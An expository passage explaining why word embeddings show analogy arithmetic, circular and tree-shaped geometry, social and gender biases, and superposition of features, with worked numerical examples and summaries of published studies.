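In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) start from meaning instead of distance. They say "king" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" have the same probabilities as the words found where "man" and "royal" both appear. For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", nearby words should have the same probabilities where "man" and "queen" both appear as where "king" and "woman" both appear.

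They show that, for any four words, the PMI row for "queen" equals king − man + woman plus a set of error terms. The paraphrase error for a context word c is

ln [p(c|man, queen) / p(c|king, woman)]

The remaining terms measure how far "king" and "woman" depend on each other, both overall and near c, minus the same quantities for "man" and "queen". They disappear if the dependence is similar in both pairs, even if neither pair is independent. A sum such as man + royal has no second pair to offset its dependence, so its errors cancel only by chance. It also keeps the shift of ln k that word2vec's random pairs cause. In an analogy, this shift cancels because both sides have two words.

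This result requires enough text for the word pairs to occur together, but no assumption about how often words occur or how their vectors are distributed. Allen and Hospedales also assume without proof that word2vec's compression approximately preserves sums. When they calculate the errors for one analogy on a small corpus, the total is smallest for "queen". Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence that the relation holds in practice. The explanation also leaves it unclear why "man" and "queen" should have the same neighbours as "king" and "woman".

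### Independent attributes

Korchinski and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that words have attributes and that each attribute independently changes how often two words occur together. Suppose two words occur together 1.54 times as often as they would by chance if both are royal or neither is, and 0.46 times as often if only one is. For gender, let the factors be 1.20 if the words match and 0.80 if they differ. "King" and "queen" are both royal but differ in gender, so they occur together 1.54 × 0.80 = 1.23 times as often as they would by chance.

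Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. In this case, the PMI of any two words is 0.6rr′ + 0.2gg′ − 0.19, which matches the values in the earlier table except for an added constant that doesn't affect the analogy. The ratio condition also follows, because switching a word from male to female changes its probability of occurring near c by a factor that does not depend on whether the word is royal.

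With d attributes, there are 2ᵈ possible words, but the PMI table has a rank of at most d + 1. If the two values of each attribute are equally common, an attribute with coefficient γ contributes an eigenvalue of 2ᵈγ. The two attributes in the example contribute 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Analogies based on attributes with smaller coefficients therefore need more dimensions.

The logarithm matters because without it, multiplying the factors creates a term that depends on the product of the two attributes, rg, which is 1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". This term adds a fourth component after the constant, royalty and gender. Its value is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for king − man + woman, but 1 for "queen". The analogy is still exact with three dimensions, but adding the fourth makes "king" the nearest word to king − man + woman.

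Korchinski and colleagues compared the two kinds of table on Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions. The logarithm gave higher accuracy than the raw ratio, which seems to conflict with the poor result for PMI that Karkada and colleagues reported. Much of the difference is probably because Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so two words that never occur together have a value of −4.6 instead of minus infinity.

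Real vocabularies do not contain a word for every combination of attributes, so the researchers also removed words at random. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they kept 15 per cent of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97 per cent of the table, and added noise to the rest. Accuracy was still excellent when the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. The model is less suited to words with several meanings, such as "bank", and to attributes that depend on one another.

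### Deleting the word pairs

According to Korchinski and colleagues, an experiment by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) shows that word2vec does not learn the analogy from sentences that mention both "king" and "queen", or both "man" and "woman". When Chiang and colleagues removed the direct word pairs for a relation from the training text, the analogies still held.

The four-word table shows how this is possible. If the entries for "king" with "queen" and for "man" with "woman" are set to 0, as if these pairs were independent, the eigenvectors for royalty and gender stay the same. Only their eigenvalues change, with royalty's falling from 2.4 to 2.0 and gender's rising from 0.8 to 1.2. The two-dimensional analogy therefore remains exact. The gender component becomes stronger because the deleted entries were positive and had made the male and female words look more alike.

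In a larger vocabulary, the deleted pairs are a tiny part of the evidence. With eight attributes, the table has 256 words and 65,536 entries, and only 256 of those entries belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. Every other word still shows whether "king" occurs more with male or female words. With d attributes, deletion changes the eigenvalues by at most order 2^(d/2), while the eigenvalues for the attributes are of order 2ᵈ. For eight attributes, these are 16 and 256, before multiplying by the size of the entries.

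Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia by setting the counts for matching pairs to zero, and accuracy hardly fell. In their simulations, however, deleting pairs added noisy components that eventually made the analogies fail in vectors with many dimensions. The four-word example also has such a component, with an eigenvalue of 0.4, but a two-dimensional model leaves it out.

### Signal and noise

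In real word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" is not exactly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". The two would be identical if every word were just a sum of independent attributes. Karkada and colleagues collected about 30 word pairs for each of several relations, such as "went" and "going", and found that the difference vectors for each relation behave like one shared vector plus random noise.

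They measured this by computing the dot products between all the difference vectors for a relation and finding the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. Random vectors give a broad group of eigenvalues, with a distribution predicted by random matrix theory. The real vectors gave such a group and one much larger eigenvalue, which corresponds closely to the average difference vector. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average nonzero one serves as a signal-to-noise ratio. It would be 1 for 30 perpendicular vectors of equal length and close to 30 for 30 nearly identical ones.

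A few of the model's strongest components made up most of the shared vector. For verb forms, many of these components related to history or change over time. Adding dimensions at first captured more of the signal, but later dimensions added mostly noise. Relations with a higher maximum signal-to-noise ratio tended to have higher analogy scores.

As an invented example, suppose two difference vectors share a component of length 1 that lies entirely within the first 50 dimensions, and each dimension adds independent noise with a variance of 0.01 to each vector. The cosine between them is then about 1/(1 + 0.01d), where d is the number of dimensions, so it falls from 0.67 with 50 dimensions to 0.33 with 200. The extra dimensions contain real information about the words, but that information is irrelevant to this relation.

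Analogy scores often stay high in more dimensions even as the parallelogram gets worse, because unrelated words are also further apart. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, Japan + (Paris − France) can move away from "Tokyo" while "Tokyo" is still the closest candidate. A correct answer therefore does not imply that the four words form a good parallelogram.

### What the analogy test measures

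The standard test also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. For king + (woman − man), the answer is the word other than "king", "woman" and "man" whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

This rule can hide large errors. Suppose that woman − man and queen − king are equally long, with a cosine of c between them. The predicted point is then √(2 − 2c) times as far from "queen" as from "king", so it is closer to "queen" only if c is above 0.5. In the invented example, the arithmetic would give the right answer in 50 dimensions without the rule, but in 200 dimensions it would return "king" unless the test excluded it. The one-dimensional version of the four-word table shows the problem even more clearly, because "king" and "queen" have identical vectors, yet excluding the question words leaves "queen" as the only possible answer.

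In a review of the evidence, Allen reports that Linzen (2016) found it essential to exclude the question words from the possible answers. Linzen also tested simpler methods, such as ignoring the first two words and taking the nearest neighbour of the third. For "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?", this method picks the word closest to "Japan". The full arithmetic did better than these methods for every type of relation, although the margin varied. The difference vector therefore usually points in a useful direction, but a high score can be partly due to the answer already being close to one of the question words.

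Performance depends heavily on the relation between the words. In a study by Levy and Goldberg that Allen reviews, word2vec's accuracy ranged from 15 to 91 per cent across relations. Performance is generally better for grammatical inflections, such as plurals, than for other relations. Köper and colleagues found much lower performance for synonyms, opposites, parts of objects and membership of a category. Most relations in the common tests are grammatical, so an average score overstates how well the arithmetic captures meaning.

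Drozd and colleagues (2016) improved performance by averaging the difference vector over many pairs with the same relation, instead of using a single pair. The signal-and-noise account would predict this improvement, since averaging reduces noise that differs between pairs. They also trained a classifier to recognise suitable answers, such as capital cities, and combined its score with similarity to the question word. This method did as well as vector arithmetic or much better, which suggests that a single difference vector describes some relations poorly.

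Rogers et al. (2017) and others questioned whether analogy scores are a good way to judge word vectors. Allen accepts that the scores can mislead but argues that the advantage of vector arithmetic over nearest neighbours still shows some relational structure. Linzen's results also support this, because relations that the arithmetic solves well in one direction, such as country to capital, tend to work in reverse too.

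### Arithmetic inside language models

With word2vec, a researcher adds and subtracts word vectors after training. A transformer could do this arithmetic itself while processing a sentence, because each layer adds its output to a running vector. If a layer added nearly the same vector to the vectors for "France" and "Japan" to move each towards the vector for its capital, it would be using a difference vector.

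Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2023 that language models implement simple vector arithmetic in the style of word2vec. Korchinski and colleagues cite studies that found directions for meaningful concepts in large language models, some of which researchers can use to control a model's behaviour. They suggest that the statistics of language are an important reason why such directions occur in both word-vector models and large language models. But their theory covers only word pairs and does not show which relations a transformer computes by adding a vector.

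## What word vectors record about time, place and society

Some attributes, such as the time of year, a date or a position on a map, vary continuously instead of having only two values as in the "king" and "queen" examples. In language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, and those for historical years lie on a curve. A linear probe can also predict a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

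### Why the months form a circle

Suppose the rate at which two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and February then have the same value in the normalised co-occurrence matrix M as August and September. Moving every month forward by one leaves the matrix unchanged, a property called translation symmetry.

Four seasons are enough to show what follows from this. The values here are invented:

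| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **winter** | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **spring** | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **summer** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **autumn** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Multiplying the matrix by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. Shifting it by one season gives (0, 1, 0, −1). This must be an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, because the shift does not change the matrix. The two lists are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. Scaled to length 1 and multiplied by √0.8, as in the earlier solution for word2vec, they give these coordinates:

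- **Winter:** (0.63, 0)
- **Spring:** (0, 0.63)
- **Summer:** (−0.63, 0)
- **Autumn:** (0, −0.63)

The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only pairwise values. The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same value for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.4 and completes two cycles per year. It raises winter and summer by 0.32 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

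The same argument works for twelve months. Month m has pairs of coordinates proportional to

cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12)

where k is the number of cycles per year. How quickly co-occurrence falls with the interval between two months determines how strong each wave is. In Wikipedia, it falls roughly exponentially. If it falls as e^(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the interval on a scale that makes the whole year 2 units long, then for many evenly spaced dates the amplitude of a wave with k cycles is proportional to

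1/√(1 + π²σ²k²)

With σ = 1, the wave with one cycle per year is about 1.9 times as strong as the wave with two. Slower waves are always stronger under this formula, so the first two principal components show a circle and later ones add finer bends.

### Years on a curve and states on a sheet

Years do not repeat, so 1700 and 2020 are at opposite ends of a line. Karkada and colleagues showed that the principal components are still waves but no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first component increases over most of the period. The second separates the middle years from the earliest and latest, so plotting the two components against each other gives an open arch. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

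They compared these predictions with word vectors computed from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves closely, with kinks at the years of the two World Wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that how often two years appear together no longer depends only on the time between them. The curve therefore reflects how people write about history as well as the order of the years.

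The waves also explain why a linear probe can predict the year. A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and adding waves improves the approximation. For evenly spaced points on a line, the theory predicts that doubling the number of components roughly halves the squared error. On a two-dimensional map, halving the error takes about four times as many components. In a test on years since 1900, the error on the 60 training years fell as predicted. However, when the probe used 60 components, it fitted those years almost perfectly, but its error on the remaining years peaked.

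For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers built a theoretical matrix in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the centres of two states. Its strongest components vary slowly across the map, which places the states on a curved sheet. The components of the Wikipedia vectors look similar. This is weaker evidence than the comparison for years, because the researchers both chose the matrix's two constants and judged the match by eye.

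### The same shapes in a language model

The theory covers word vectors, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with two billion weights. They gave the model short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the vector of the last token. The vectors for months formed a circle, those for years formed an open, rippled curve, and those for states varied slowly across the map.

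Some of the differences came from how the model splits text into tokens. It reads years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have more similar vectors than the theory predicts. For the states, the strongest component separated two-token names, such as New York, from the others, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

In static word vectors, "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a common verb, so the researchers excluded it when computing the principal components. Gemma's vector for "May" was also off the circle when the prompt was the month alone, but this distortion faded over the layers when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. Pair statistics can therefore account for the circle, but not for how the model distinguishes the month from the verb.

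### Removing the month pairs

To test whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months, Karkada and colleagues set all the entries for pairs of months in M to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered matrix, which covered 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, again with "May" excluded, and the dot products between them came close to the deleted values.

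Information about the order of the months comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while the opposite is true of "beach". Each seasonal word gives some evidence about where a month belongs in the year. A much smaller matrix, with only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, was enough to recover the order without any month pairs, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough. The researchers picked the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched those of the months, so this experiment shows that a few words can be enough, but not how common such words are.

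The deletion changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. When the vocabulary contains many seasonal words, the strongest eigenvectors barely change, for the same reason that analogies still work after researchers delete the direct word pairs.

This result depends on compression. A model with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the altered matrix exactly, including the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions, the model has to use the strongest patterns in the whole vocabulary, and these imply which months are close together. Its vectors can therefore contain a relation missing from the direct counts.

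### Trees, chords and stars

Some words form a hierarchical tree, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database of such relations between English nouns, and found that words closer together in the tree occur together more often on average. If co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree, swapping two equal branches leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. As a result, the matrix's components separate large branches before smaller ones. For a tree of organisms, the first component has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

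To check whether this holds more widely, the researchers sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. The main components of the word2vec vectors matched the predictions much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. The same was true of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. The researchers left out words with several meanings within the set of candidates, so the results do not show how ambiguous words fit into a hierarchy.

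Park and colleagues reported that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. They explained that this is useful because a model can then switch between bird and fish without changing whether the text is about an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in vectors they computed from a simple formula for co-occurrence. The angles alone are therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, although the model might still use the angles.

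Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other symmetries. Here, a symmetry is a set of rearrangements of the words that leaves their co-occurrence matrix unchanged. Group theory, which describes such sets, determines which patterns the eigenvectors can have, so only the strength of each pattern depends on the text.

Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every chord up by the same interval, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. The researchers replaced each group of entries that should be equal under these changes with the group's average, which left 19 different values in the matrix. These values explained 82 per cent of the variation in the original matrix. The strongest pair of components arranged the chords in the circle of fifths, a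 standard diagram of how keys are related. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

They also examined 188 stars and constellations whose vectors form a sphere in language models. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. Five of seven language models had these patterns in the expected order. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine between the objects' predicted and actual positions was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

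Storan and colleagues tested whether this structure could come from text by computing word vectors from four astronomy books with a total of 131,000 tokens. The average cosine was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long contained almost no sign of the objects' positions, because most of their names have other meanings there. However, the researchers had selected the four books from 24 because the books' word counts correlated with positions in the sky. The result therefore shows that some books contain the structure, but gives little evidence of how common it is in a language model's training data. The researchers also note that the theory makes no prediction for the many groups of words that lack this symmetry.

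### From the corpus to the world

Researchers have used word vectors to study stereotypes and to look for new materials. These studies combine claims that need different evidence. Comparing the vectors with word counts is enough to check that they describe the corpus. Checking whether the corpus describes the world requires an independent measurement, such as a census. To test whether the vectors predict something nobody has written yet, researchers have to wait for later results or hide recent ones from the model.

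The kinks around the World Wars show why the first two claims need to be separate. The vectors accurately reflect Wikipedia's attention to those years, even though time passed at the same rate during the wars as at any other time.

### A gender direction in the news

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They kept 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, each with a vector of 300 numbers, and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". Along the resulting direction, the occupations furthest toward "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest toward "he" included maestro, philosopher and captain.

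They also used the direction to generate analogies and asked ten US-based crowd workers whether each one reflected a gender stereotype. At least five of the ten said it did for pairs such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. Other pairs, such as queen–king, differ in gender by definition. The analogy in the paper's title is weaker evidence than the positions of the occupations, because the standard test excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Under that rule, "computer programmer" could not have been the answer for "woman" even if it was the closest word.

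Counting adjacent words would have given misleading results. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", probably because people leave out what they take for granted. But the vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words, because word2vec also uses all the other words that appear near "nurse". For the same reason, the vectors for the months keep their order after researchers delete the pairs of months from the data.

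Gender can also affect the similarity of two gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounts for 67 per cent of this association. For "pitcher", which is a position in softball, the figure was −1 per cent.

Such associations matter when software uses the vectors. In a hypothetical example, a search engine ranks the nearly identical web pages of two computer science students, one named John and the other Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, the search engine could rank John's page above Mary's, whether or not the news describes the world accurately.

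### The word-embedding association test

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a statistical test for such associations. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts. The word-embedding version compares two sets of target words, such as science words and arts words, with two sets of attribute words A and B, such as male and female words. For each target word w, it computes

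s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose that science words have an average cosine of 0.30 with male words and 0.22 with female words, while arts words have averages of 0.24 and 0.29. The average of s is then 0.08 for science words and −0.05 for arts words, a difference of 0.13. To test whether this could be due to chance, researchers divide the target words between the two sets in other ways and recompute the difference. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible divisions. If only 13 of them give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.001.

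Caliskan and colleagues found that word vectors reproduced many of the biases that the psychological test had measured in people. For example, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same with larger lists of emotional words, but no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names.

According to *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019), Caliskan and colleagues concluded that texts contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". How accurate the imprints are depends on what they are supposed to describe. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that Caliskan and colleagues' word-vector test combines explicit bias, which people state openly, with implicit bias, which the psychological test was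 designed to detect. Word vectors cannot separate the two, because both affect which words occur together. More directly, Caliskan and colleagues compared each occupation's distance from female names with official US employment statistics, as *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) reports.

### A century of stereotypes and the census

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, made this comparison over time. They averaged the vectors for words such as "he" and "male" to get one vector for men, and did the same for women. The bias of a list of words is then

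bias = average of (distance to men − distance to women)

so it is positive if the words are closer to women.

In the Google News vectors, each occupation's bias was clearly related to the logarithm of its ratio of women to men in 2015. A straight line accounts for 46 per cent of the variation (r² = 0.46). Occupations with about as many women as men had almost no bias on average. The news texts came from several years, so the comparison with 2015 is only approximate.

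They also used nine sets of vectors that others had trained on American books and other historical texts, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. In every decade, an occupation's bias was related to the proportion of women in it, and the relation changed little. For example, a bias of −0.05 consistently corresponded to a workforce that was about 12 per cent women. As more women entered these occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average bias moved closer to zero. The relation within each decade is better evidence that bias tracks employment than the similar trends over time, since many things changed steadily over those years.

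The vectors followed stereotypes more closely than employment. Crowd workers, who may not have been representative of the US population, rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. Their ratings had an r² of 0.66 with the bias in the vectors, compared with 0.41 for employment figures in the same occupations. When Garg and colleagues used both to predict the bias, only the ratings made a statistically significant contribution. The vectors may therefore provide evidence about attitudes in periods without surveys, but they should not replace a census.

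The researchers checked the historical vectors against surveys from 1977 and 1990, in which people had rated how stereotypically male or female each of 230 adjectives was. Both sets of ratings correlated with the adjectives' gender associations in the vectors from the same decade. The adjectives most closely associated with women changed from "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in the 1910s to "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in the 1990s. The largest shift came in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. This timing fits the view that the movement changed how people wrote about women, but it does not show that the movement caused the shift.

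Ambiguous words are also a problem for such studies. "Smith" was the occupation closest to white surnames because Smith is itself a common surname, so Garg and colleagues excluded it from their comparison with the census.

### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the stereotypes. They changed the vectors of words that are gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse", so that each would be equally far from "he" and "she". They left gendered words such as "queen" unchanged. By their own measures, this greatly reduced the bias, and the vectors could still be used to solve analogies.

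Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that such methods mostly hide the bias. They tested two methods and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still contained information about gender, which they could recover. An invented example with two dimensions shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is the position along the he–she direction:

| Word | Original vector | After removing the direction |
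|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.4, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| receptionist | (0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.4, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| architect | (−0.5, −0.4) | (0, −0.4) |

Each of the four words is now as far from "he" as from "she", if those two words differ only in the first coordinate. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so someone who knows which other occupations are stereotypically female can guess the original position of "nurse". Gender affects how often a word occurs with many others, so it affects word vectors in more than one direction, just as seasonal words preserve the order of the months.

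The gender direction is still meaningful despite this objection, because it corresponds to a difference between male and female words in the corpus, and removing it changes some results. But vectors that score zero along this one direction can still contain information about gender. Dev also considered exchanging gendered words in the training text, which affects a word's neighbours as well as its position along the direction.

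### Predicting new materials

Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) used word vectors to look for materials with useful properties. They trained a model similar to word2vec on about 3.3 million materials science abstracts, without labels or rules of chemistry. One target was thermoelectric materials, which turn a difference in temperature into electricity. The model ranked candidates by the dot product between the vectors for a material, such as PbTe (lead telluride), and a word such as "thermoelectrics" (*Recent Advances and Applications of Deep Learning Methods in Materials Science*, 2021).

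A material can have a high score even if no abstract has called it thermoelectric. Its name may occur near words, such as those for crystal structures or related properties, that also occur near the names of known thermoelectrics. The compressed vectors then link the material to "thermoelectric" even though the direct counts do not, much as they still place January close to February after researchers delete that pair.

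The researchers tested this by training on abstracts published before a given date and checking the ranking against later papers. According to the 2021 review, the method might have predicted many of the thermoelectric materials reported afterwards. This is better evidence of prediction than finding known thermoelectrics near the word "thermoelectrics", because the model was not trained on the later papers. The researchers also published a list of promising candidates from the literature available at the time.

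However, a later paper about a material does not show that the material is a good thermoelectric. Researchers tend to study compounds that resemble known thermoelectrics, so the vectors may partly predict which materials people will choose to test. A stronger check would be to make highly ranked candidates and comparable low-ranked materials, then have people measure them without knowing which is which. It is unclear whether anyone has independently tested the 2019 list in this way.

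The approach has spread within the field. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) calls the 2019 study the defining demonstration that vectors from unlabelled text can reveal associations never stated in the literature. It also describes a similar study of half a million polymer papers, which found associations between materials and properties without labelled data. However, each material has only one static vector, so the ranking cannot distinguish between the conditions under which researchers studied it, even if those conditions affect its performance.

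## How a vector holds more features than it has dimensions

A 300-dimensional space has at most 300 mutually perpendicular directions. Text contains far more features than that, including people, places, topics and grammatical patterns, so a network that gave each feature its own perpendicular direction would have to leave most of them out. It can represent more features if their directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition.

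### How many directions fit

The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions is their dot product, a sum of d products. Each product is about 1/d in size and as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √d × 1/d = 1/√d. The typical cosine is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.058 in 300 and 0.016 in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 random directions form about 5 billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of those pairs has a cosine outside ±0.1. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

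Features stored this way interfere with each other. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction. If only that feature is active, with strength 1, the result is exactly 1. Each other active feature adds the small cosine between its direction and the one being read. With 20 others active in 300 dimensions, these cosines add up to about √(20/300) ≈ 0.26.

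Suppose the later layer counts any reading above 0.5 as a detection. About 3 per cent of the inactive features would then exceed that threshold by chance. With 2,000 features in total, that gives about 50 false detections, compared with 20 active features. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference from 20 active features is only 0.07, and false detections almost never happen. With 200 features active in 300 dimensions, the interference is 0.82, nearly as large as the signal. The scheme can therefore represent a large number of features, but only if few are active at once.

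More elaborate methods can search for a small set of features that together explain the whole vector, but a network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the vector's entries. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that these two ways of reading features have different limits. Even with weighted sums, one layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, if few enough of them are active. This result is theoretical and does not show that trained models come close to the limit.

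### Word senses as sums

"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but word2vec gives it one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that this vector is close to a weighted sum:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

Here v(tie₁) is the vector the clothing sense would have if someone had labelled every occurrence of the word by sense. Each weight is a sense's share of the occurrences, so a sense that accounts for 70 per cent of them has a weight of 0.7.

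The proof uses a variant of the random-walk model of text described earlier. In this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. The average context vector for all occurrences of "tie" is a weighted average of the average context vectors for each sense, and the linear transformation preserves the weights.

To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words in Wikipedia into single invented words and learned a vector for each invented word. With ten such pairs, the average cosine between the learned vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was still about 0.76. The sum is only an approximation, since even with ten pairs the squared error was about 30 per cent of the predicted vector's squared length.

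The senses can't be found from the vector for "tie" alone, because there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others. But the clothing sense of "tie" should share a direction with "jacket" and "shoe". Arora and colleagues therefore looked for one set of directions A₁, A₂ and so on that could serve all words, and minimised

Σ_w ‖v_w − Σⱼ α_wj Aⱼ‖²

while allowing each word at most five nonzero weights. This method is called sparse coding. They settled on about 2,000 directions for vectors of 300 numbers, nearly seven times as many directions as dimensions.

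The five directions for "tie" were close to words for clothing (trousers, blouse), sports seasons (teams, league), match results (goalless, equaliser), wiring (cables, wire) and opera (soprano, baritone). The opera direction was an error, as the last one or two directions for a word often were. In another test, the method picked an ambiguous word's real senses from 20 candidates. When it picked four, 65 per cent of its choices were right and it found 75 per cent of the real senses, similar to how non-native speakers performed.

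### Dropping features or superposing them

Arora and colleagues explained sums of senses by how text combines a word's uses. Elhage and colleagues asked when training leads a network to put unrelated features into superposition. They trained small networks to squeeze n features x into a vector h with only m numbers, then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In the artificial data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

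Without the ReLU function, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis keeps the strongest components. With ReLU, the network does the same when features are usually active, but not when they are rare. In one experiment, it had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

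The reason is easiest to see with two equally important features and a single number h. The network can drop the second feature by setting h = x₁ and always outputting the average value of x₂. Or it can set h = x₁ − x₂, then recover x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active, in which case they partly cancel. If each is active with probability p, the expected losses are p/3 − p²/4 for dropping and p²/3 for superposing:

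| Probability of being active | Loss from dropping | Loss from superposing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Superposing is the better of these two solutions whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, dropping the second feature causes an error every time that feature is active, while superposing causes one only when both features are active, which happens in 1 per cent of cases. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments too, the best solution changed abruptly as they varied the features' rarity and importance.

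ReLU makes superposition worthwhile because it sets negative interference to zero, and a negative bias b can also remove small positive interference. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which of these results would carry over to real networks. In similar toy models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that networks represent frequent features better than rare ones and that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly during training, changes the degree of superposition.

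### Units that respond to unrelated things

The pentagon shows what superposition does to single units. Its five directions have these coordinates:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 2 has a positive value for both B and C, which may have nothing in common. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The same arrangement would explain why InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. A car and a dog's head rarely occupy the same part of a photograph, so the same units can represent both with little interference.

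A unit can be polysemantic without superposition, because an arbitrary rotation, as in word2vec's vectors, mixes perpendicular features in every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues expect features to line up with single units only where the architecture distinguishes those units, for example by applying ReLU to each one, and even there superposition can prevent this alignment.

### Sparse autoencoders

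If features are directions of which only a few are active at a time, sparse coding should be able to recover them from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. From an activation vector x, it computes the strength of each of F features and then rebuilds the vector from their directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

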